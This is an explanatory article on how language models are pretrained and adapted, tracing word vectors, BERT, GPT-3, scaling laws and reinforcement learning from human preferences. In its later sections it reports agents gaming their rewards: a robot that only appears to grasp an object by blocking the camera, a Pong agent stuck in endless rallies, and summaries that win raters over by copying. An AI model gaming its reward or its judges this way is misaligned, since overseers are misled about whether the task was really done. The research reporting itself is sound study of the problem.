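# Foundation models and the use of human preferences after pretraining

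## How a language model is pretrained and then adapted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such networks, which their developers build in two steps. In the first step, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Since 2021 researchers have called the pretrained network a foundation model because it can be adapted to many uses. The second step, adaptation, fits this general model to a particular use, such as answering questions or writing software. Since 2022 adaptation has usually included training on human judgements of the model's outputs.

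### What the model computes

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

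Each run of the network gives probabilities for only the next token. To produce a paragraph, the software around the network picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Always picking the most probable token makes the prose generic and repetitive, so most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after sharpening them. A setting called the temperature controls the sharpening by dividing every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Because the draw is random, asking the same question twice can produce two different answers.

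### What pretraining minimises

Pretraining starts from a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, have random values. Its predictions are useless at first. Training needs a measure of how bad they are, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which compares the predicted probabilities *p* with the correct ones *y* over the whole vocabulary:

$$L_t = -\sum_{w} y_t[w]\,\log p_t[w]$$

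In running text the correct answer at each position is the one token that actually stands next. So *y* is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others, every other term of the sum vanishes, and what remains is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the real next token. The average over *T* predictions is the quantity that pretraining minimises:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

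The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The example below uses the sentence "So long and thanks for all the fish", with each word counted as one token. The probabilities of "all" and "the" come from Jurafsky and Martin's example, and the other five are invented to complete the sum.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Loss (−ln of the probability) |
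|---|---|---|---|
| So | long | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| So long | and | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| So long and | thanks | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| So long and thanks | for | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| So long and thanks for | all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| So long and thanks for all | the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| So long and thanks for all the | fish | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The seven losses add up to about 11.5, an average of 1.64. A network that gave every correct token a probability of 0.19 would have the same average loss. Most of the total comes from the opening words, where almost anything could follow.

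A training step then works backwards through the network, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. If the step doubled the probability of "long" from 0.02 to 0.04, the loss in the first row would drop from 3.91 to 3.22 and the average from 1.64 to 1.54. During training the network always receives the true preceding words rather than its own predictions, so a mistake early in a sentence does not affect later predictions.

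Next-token prediction needs no human labels, because the right answer at each position is the next token in the text. Training a network to tell spam from ordinary mail, by contrast, requires people to label thousands of messages. The supply of pretraining data therefore depends on how much usable text exists, and hardly at all on how many people a developer can pay to label it. In *Lecture 1* of his course on language-model training, Lambert says that developers usually train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much as they use. Developers often use far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that would give the best model for a fixed training budget. Recent commercial systems use hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).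 The extra training saves money later, since a smaller model that has trained for longer costs less to run.

Training a network only to predict text can teach it useful things because good prediction is hard and knowledge makes much of it easier. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest reliably, a network needs some working procedure for multiplication. Similarly, knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it predict her name in a sentence about the book's author. Jurafsky and Martin note that a network may also learn undesirable associations, such as linking professors with men if the training text often has "he" after "The professor said that". Learning either kind of regularity lowers the loss.

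### The same request in three settings

A base model is a network that has been pretrained but not trained further. The text a user gives it is called a prompt. Pretraining only trains the model to produce likely continuations of text, so the model may not answer a question in the prompt.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a well-known example of a base model continuing a prompt instead of answering it. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, then OpenAI's main base model, continued with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is an absurd reply but quite a good prediction, because the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. The output doesn't show whether GPT-3 had any usable knowledge of the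 moon landing, since a model with that knowledge could have produced the same text.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook's chapter on post-training, reproduce a second failure from the same early work. Given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", the model wrote in English that the small dog crossed the road. Sometimes a model gives the correct answer but then continues with other material. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation began correctly with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009.

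One remedy is to change the text around the request without changing the model's parameters. Suppose the prompt begins with a request to explain rain to a 6-year-old, followed by two simple sentences about clouds. Next comes the same request about magnets, again with a short explanation, and the moon-landing request comes last. Because an explanation follows each earlier request, the most likely continuation is an explanation of the moon landing. A prompt like this, which includes a few worked examples of the task, is called a few-shot prompt. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers can still improve the output, so the examples seem to work mainly by showing what the task is and what form the output should take. The same method can turn a base model into a rough chatbot. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt that consisted of fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful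 assistant, after which the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

The other remedy is to change the model. According to OpenAI, InstructGPT is GPT-3 after further training, for which people wrote example answers and ranked several of the system's outputs. Given the moon-landing request with no examples around it, InstructGPT produced a text that begins "People went to the moon". Lambert's half-sentence about the president shows the same contrast. Tülu 3 405B, a model with this kind of later training, completed it with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both systems still generate text one token at a time from next-token probabilities, but further training has changed those probabilities so that an answer is now the most likely text to follow a question.

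Not all base models behave like GPT-3. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the outputs into answers and continuations. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate of answers, and they call it "a nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 base models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered every time. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining data. This is plausible, because the developers did use question-and-answer pairs in pretraining the mathematical versions. A base model continues documents of the kinds it was trained on, so if enough of those documents are questions with answers, it will respond like an assistant even before it is adapted to be one.

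### The stages, and what each form of adaptation needs

Midtraining is a stage between the bulk of pretraining and the training that produces an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and offers a working one. Under this definition, midtraining mixes general text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, and uses less data than pretraining but more than later stages. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual targets as mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts, and *OctoThinker* (2025) adds preparation for the later stages. The simplest approach is to count midtraining as the last part of pretraining. A base model may then already have had a fair amount of practice with instructions, and this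 has become more likely as midtraining has spread. Lambert says in his lecture that midtraining is making base models more flexible.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it usually combines several methods. Prompting also adapts a model, but it requires no training.

Prompting uses an instruction and at most a handful of worked examples as its data. Companies prompt even fully trained assistants by placing a system prompt, a text with standing instructions, before the user's message. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long.

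Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with responses for the model to imitate. People can write these pairs, developers can convert them from older datasets, and other language models can generate them. The loss is the same as in the worked example above, except that the sum usually covers only the response tokens. For the moon-landing request, the model would receive the request and a human explanation, and the loss would depend on the probability the model assigned to each word of the explanation. According to Jurafsky and Martin, SFT costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs.

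Preference training needs two or more outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. In one published pair, the prompt is a question about whether garlic helps with colds. The judge preferred the reply that it can help but may make you stink over one that called garlic perhaps one of the best natural antibiotics. This method is attractive because judging is easier than writing, so someone who could not have written either reply can still choose between them.

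Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a way to score the model's outputs. The model responds to a prompt, the scorer gives the response a number, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less probable. The scorer may be a program that checks the answer to an arithmetic problem. It may also be a reward model, which is a second network trained on preference data. Developers who use a reward model usually add a penalty for diverging too far from the model they started with. Training with a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is also a form of preference training.

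SFT trains a model to copy a given text token by token, whereas reinforcement learning uses whole outputs the model has produced, both good and bad. This gives reinforcement learning more freedom, but also makes it depend on what the model can already do. Liu and colleagues point out that if a model never produces a correct answer to a problem, no attempt earns a reward and training has nothing to reinforce.

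All of these methods start from an existing base model, and two questions about this have recurred throughout their history. One is why developers should build on a single general model when someone who wants a translation system could train a network only to translate. The other is how much the people who write demonstrations and compare outputs after pretraining can still shape what a system knows, can do and values, since they may only be choosing among behaviours that the base model could already produce.

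## 2013 to 2020: one pretrained model replaces many task-specific models

Until about 2018, people who wanted a translation system usually trained a network only to translate. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle text, worked on translation, question answering and name detection as separate problems. Each had its own labelled data and often its own network design. Between 2013 and 2020, the part these systems shared grew from a table of word vectors to an entire network.

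### Word vectors

Many programs of the early 2010s represented a word by its position in a vocabulary list. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, pointed out that these numbers don't show which words are similar. If "dog" is word 4,017 and "puppy" is word 11,260, nothing a program learns about "dog" helps it with "puppy". Their method, word2vec, gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adjusts those numbers by training on a prediction task. *A Survey of Neural Network Techniques for Feature Extraction from Text* (2017) describes two versions, one that predicts a word from the words on either side of it and one that predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Because "dog" and "puppy" tend to have similar neighbours, they get similar vectors.

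Training the word vectors needed no labels and took less than a day on 1.6 billion words of text. Anyone could then copy the vectors into a system that took words as input. GloVe, a similar method from 2014, spread the same way. By 2018, pretrained word vectors were a standard component of most leading systems, according to *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018).

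However, these systems shared only their input word vectors. A question-answering network started with better information about words but still had to learn from its own labelled examples how words combine into sentences. Each word also had the same vector in every context, so "bank" had one vector for both rivers and money. In a second paper on word2vec, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) acknowledged that word vectors ignore word order and can't represent idiomatic phrases. For example, the meanings of "Canada" and "Air" don't combine to give the meaning of "Air Canada". They found common phrases and gave each one its own vector, which addressed the problem with idioms but not the one with word order.

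### 2018: reusing a network that reads sentences

Peters and colleagues reused a whole language model instead of a table. They trained a network to predict the next word and, running in the other direction, the previous word, on about 30 million sentences. When this network reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a vector for every word, and above the lowest layer these vectors depend on the rest of the sentence. Their method, ELMo, combines the layers into one vector for the word at position *k*:

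$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j\,\mathbf{h}_{k,j}$$

Here **h**ₖ,ⱼ is the vector from layer *j*, the weights *s*ⱼ add up to one, and γ scales the result. Each task has its own learned weights and scale, while the language model stays fixed. The weights help because lower layers hold more information about grammar, higher layers hold more about meaning in context, and tasks differ in which they need.

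Adding ELMo vectors improved existing systems on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried, reducing errors by 6% to 25%. On SQuAD, where a system must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. But each task still had its own system. For instance, only the system that worked out which names and pronouns refer to the same person needed a component for ranking earlier mentions.

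Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, retrained the language model itself for each task. *Low-Shot Classification* (2019) describes the three stages of their method, ULMFiT. The model first learns to predict words in general text, ideally only once per language. It then does the same with text from the target task, such as customer reviews. Finally, the developer adds two new layers and trains the whole network on labelled examples. A single three-layer design outperformed highly engineered systems on six text-classification tasks. Howard and Ruder compared their approach to computer vision, where researchers already started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

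OpenAI's first GPT model, also from 2018, applied fine-tuning to a wider range of tasks. It was a Transformer, a network design from 2017 that makes good use of parallel hardware, and had about 100 million parameters. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that GPT averaged 75.1 on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while the best earlier results averaged 74.0. The gain was small, but GPT needed very little design work for each task.

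### BERT and T5: reusing the whole network

GPT-1 processed text from left to right, so its representation of each word depended only on the words before it. Predicting the next word requires this restriction, but it loses useful information when the full sentence is available. In "The ___ barked all night", the best clue to the missing word comes after the gap. Devlin and colleagues at Google therefore trained BERT to fill gaps using the words on both sides.

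BERT's training procedure picked 15% of the tokens at random. It replaced 80% of these with a marker that hid the original, replaced 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The network had to predict the original token at each chosen position, and the cross-entropy loss was computed only at those positions. The procedure didn't always use the marker because the marker never appeared in the labelled examples used later, and a network that had learned to make predictions only at markers would have been badly prepared for ordinary text. BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source document. The training text was 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

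To adapt BERT, a developer adds one output layer and trains all the parameters on labelled examples. This training took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rented AI hardware, for each result in the BERT paper. The table gives test scores from 2018 for the larger version of BERT, which had 340 million parameters. The scores for earlier systems are the best results before GPT-1 on GLUE, those of the top single system on SQuAD 2.0, and those of a baseline with ELMo vectors on SWAG.

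| Test | Earlier systems | GPT-1 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average of eight tasks | 74.0 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
| CoLA (part of GLUE): is a sentence acceptable English? | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| RTE (part of GLUE): does one sentence follow from another? | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0: find the answer in a passage, if there is one | 78.0 | not reported | 83.1 |
| SWAG: choose the most plausible continuation | 59.2 | 78.0 | 86.3 |

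Part of this gain came from reading in both directions. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of the smaller BERT on the same data, and it scored 77.8 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9 for the two-directional version. On MNLI, the largest GLUE task, the difference was under two points.

The results on small datasets mattered most for the choice between shared and separate models. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, far too few to train a large network from scratch. On MRPC, a paraphrase test with 3,600 examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with a three-layer BERT to 87.8% with a 24-layer one. A large network pretrained on other text could therefore help even on tasks with very little data.

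In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) write that research practice changed when BERT arrived. Self-supervised language modelling had been a "subarea" that developed alongside others before 2019, but it became more of a "substrate" for the field as using BERT became the norm. They describe this as a sociological turning point because the technique was already several years old, but researchers now accepted that one model could be useful for so many tasks. This is a judgement by people in the field, but it fits the practice they report. By 2021, almost all leading language systems were adapted from a few models such as BERT and T5, and Google's search engine used BERT as one of its signals. They call this reliance on a few models homogenization.

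Fine-tuning BERT still produced a separate copy for each task, with its own output layer. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) removed these output layers by giving every task text as input and text as output. For translation, its model T5 receives "translate English to German: That is good." and learns to write "Das ist gut." For a task like RTE, it receives the premise "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis that the speaker feels animosity towards them, and it learns to write "entailment". Every task can then use the same network, loss and way of generating output. The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters, about 32 times as many as BERT. Its pretraining text was about 750 gigabytes of filtered English web pages. Among other things, the filters removed every page with a curly bracket to exclude computer code,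 which developers now include deliberately.

### GPT-3: reusing the network unchanged

Fine-tuning requires new labelled data for every task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that this usually means thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They also worried that a large network fine-tuned on a narrow dataset could exploit accidental patterns in it, so its benchmark score would overstate its ability. People, by contrast, can often do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples.

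OpenAI had already tried this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers specified the task in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters. GPT-2 performed poorly, correctly answering only 4% of the questions in a test called Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues expected a larger model to do better. GPT-3 had almost the same design but 175 billion parameters, and it trained on 300 billion tokens.

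They call the method in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the text in front of it. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a word into French. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and the few-shot prompts for GPT-3 typically had 10 to 100. GPT-3's results in 2020 varied widely between tasks:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
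|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage (% correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| QuAC: questions in a teacher-student dialogue (F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive because the earlier system had been trained on the task and could search 21 million documents, whereas GPT-3 had only its parameters and the prompt.

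Including one example in the prompt lowered GPT-3's score on LAMBADA. Without examples, nothing indicates to a language model that the missing word must end the sentence, so it also gives probability to words that would continue it. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make the requirement clear, but Brown and colleagues suggest that one isn't enough for the model to recognise the pattern. They leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from pretraining. A significant minority of the LAMBADA passages also seem to have been in GPT-3's training data, but Brown and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on the score.

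GPT-3 did badly on QuAC. Even with examples, it scored 30 points below the best fine-tuned system and 13 below a baseline built on ELMo. It also failed on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, scoring 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Rewording the prompt didn't help. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. Part of the explanation may be that it processes text from left to right, which Devlin and colleagues had argued in 2018 was a poor fit for sentence-level tasks.

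On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. In 2020, anyone with plenty of labelled data therefore still had good reason to fine-tune. Prompting was most attractive for the many tasks without such data.

### The scaling laws of 2020

OpenAI had grounds to expect a return from a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how the cross-entropy loss changes with scale. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss followed power laws:

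$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the computation used, and the constants with subscript *c* come from fitting the curves. Each law holds when the other resources are not the bottleneck, and the third also assumes a model of the best size for the budget. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or 0.95, and ten times the computation multiplies it by 0.89. The returns diminished, but very regularly, and details such as the depth of the network made little difference.

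This regularity made a large training run less risky, since a developer could fit the curve on small models and estimate a large model's loss before training it. Larger models also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model with 2.7 times the parameters, stopped early, could reach the same loss as a smaller model trained until it had almost stopped improving, using 65% less computation. Although the models were trained on web pages, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on web pages.

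The laws favoured one large pretraining run over several smaller ones. Suppose ten teams have equal computing budgets and each plans to pretrain a model for its own product. The third law predicts that pooling their budgets for one run would give a loss about 11% lower than any of them could reach alone, and all ten could adapt the resulting model. This is an inference, because Kaplan and colleagues compared large models with small ones, not shared models with separate ones. It also ignores what a team could gain by training only on text from its own field.

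With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude in computation and saw at most a slight departure from the power law. Kaplan and colleagues had said that it was still necessary to check whether a lower loss meant better performance on relevant tasks. Brown and colleagues found that it did across a broad range of tasks, but not on WiC. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that performance on some other tasks plateaus or even declines with scale while the average loss falls smoothly. The scaling laws therefore predicted general improvement better than they predicted results on any particular task.

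Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing a computing budget between model size and data didn't last. They recommended using ten times more computation to train a model about five times larger on only twice as much data. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the ratio of 20 given earlier.

No one could explain at the time why the scaling laws held. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, present what they call the first theory to predict the exponents for modern language models, but it covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, still describe first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings. Developers who invested because of the scaling curves were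 extrapolating from a pattern that Kaplan and colleagues expected to break down eventually.

### The GPT-3 API

Google's researchers published the parameters of BERT and T5, so users could download the models and train them for their own tasks. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced an API that let a customer's software send a prompt to the model and receive a continuation. OpenAI contrasted this general "text in, text out" interface with AI systems designed for one use.

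Reddit, the study service Quizlet and the legal-research company Casetext were among the companies that tried OpenAI's API before launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, and approved customers could use it free for the first two months. Later in 2020 OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applications for access and agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. Customers in quite different businesses could now use the same model, although they had to word their prompts carefully to get answers because it was a base model.

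## 2017 to 2020: human comparisons become a training signal

The pretraining loss doesn't measure whether the text a network generates is accurate or useful, and no one has a formula for those qualities. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used simulated robots and video games to show that human comparisons could replace such a formula. By 2020, OpenAI had applied the method to language models.

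### Goals that people can recognise but not write down

Reinforcement learning depends on a score, or reward. Video games supply one, but someone who wants a robot to do a backflip must invent a formula to score the attempts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers spent two hours writing one for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a sum in which height had a weight of 0.3 and backward sliding a weight of 0.05. Hopper learned to flip, but much less elegantly than a version trained on human judgements. Most people who want a backflip don't know how much weight to give height, but they can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

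Demonstrations can also convey a goal, but people can't easily demonstrate movements for a body so unlike their own. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked only for comparisons. While the agent (the network that controls the robot or game character) practised, the software sent a person pairs of one- to two-second video clips. The person picked the better clip, or marked the pair as equal or impossible to compare. A reward model adjusted its scores to fit these choices, and the agent trained to raise those scores. These steps ran at the same time, so the person kept seeing new behaviour as the agent improved.

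The reward model made the method practical because people had to judge less than 1% of an agent's practice, which may take thousands of hours. Earlier researchers had also trained agents on human preferences, but on much simpler tasks.

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched training on the real reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score with a standard learning method. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas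 people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

The method also taught behaviours that had no reward function. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a researcher's time. Another simulated robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari game would cost about $36 for human judging, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing.

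In one test, the reward model learned only from clips recorded at the start of training, so its scores were a poor guide to the agent's later behavior. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up endless identical rallies. Agents could also exploit human judges' mistakes. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

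### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues turned comparisons into rewards with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers output *y*₁ to output *y*₂ when their rewards are *r*(*y*₁) and *r*(*y*₂):

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

This is the softmax formula with two options. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions. For a video clip, *r* is the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10%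 of the time, so the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

Training the reward model means finding rewards that make the recorded choices probable. If *y*ᵥ is the output that the judge preferred and *y*ₗ the one the judge rejected, the loss for that comparison is:

$$L(r)=-\log P(y_v \succ y_l)$$

If the reward model gives 0.5 to the preferred output and 1.5 to the rejected one, it predicts the judge's choice with a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two rewards, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss drops to 0.31. This is the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, with the judge's choice in place of the correct next token.

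### Applying the method to GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In their simpler tasks, the model continued excerpts from books. Raters working through Scale AI saw four continuations and chose the most positive one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. Because judging text requires some understanding of it, the reward model started as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

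Training on the reward alone would have made the text incoherent. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with an automatic reward, a classifier that recognises positive product reviews. Both sample continuations for one prompt contained the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier was trained on real reviews, so its score was unreliable on text so unlike them.

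They therefore added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model in training gives to output *y* after prompt *x*, and let ρ(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the starting model gives to it. Training then aims to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]$$

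The first term is the average reward of the trained model's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If training doubles an output's probability, the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 0.69, and KL is the average of these logarithms over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how much reward a given change must add to outweigh its penalty. In the book tasks the raters judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

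After training on 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Training on 20,000 brought no clear improvement. So few comparisons were probably enough because pretraining had already taught GPT-2 to distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

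Summarisation required far more data. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons per dataset to train GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters preferred the results to human-written summaries 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, even though most of the sentences were copied word for word from the source. The table shows the share of sentences that did not appear in the source and the number of summaries, out of 30, that the researchers judged accurate, both from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

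| Source of the summaries | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7% | 98.9% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-2 without further training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-2 after preference training | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 | 26 |
| GPT-2 after both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 | 11 |

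Copying had an advantage, since a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. The model was also fairly selective about what it copied. Its output began with the first three words of a news article 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative label.

This doesn't explain why raters preferred copied text to good human summaries. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's output. The researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suggests that raters wanted to work fast and followed a simple rule, "if the summary copies, then select it." Training had successfully matched the model to the raters' choices, but those choices poorly reflected what the researchers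 meant by a good summary. The task was also difficult. Even the researchers agreed with one another on the best of four outputs only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model trained towards the outputs that raters liked least. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished.

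### Better summaries through better ratings

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data. They had collected judgements continuously during training, which left little time to check them, and they planned to collect later data in batches. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this plan and again focused on Reddit posts. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. The researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often their judgements matched the researchers'. Contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

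Stiennon and colleagues added a stage to the training by first fine-tuning a GPT-style model on human-written summaries. They then fitted a reward model to 64,832 pairwise comparisons of summaries. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model instead of the base model.

Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. On this task, training on human comparisons therefore improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did. The models trained on comparisons also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all of their feedback had been on Reddit posts, which suggests that they had learned something about summaries in general.

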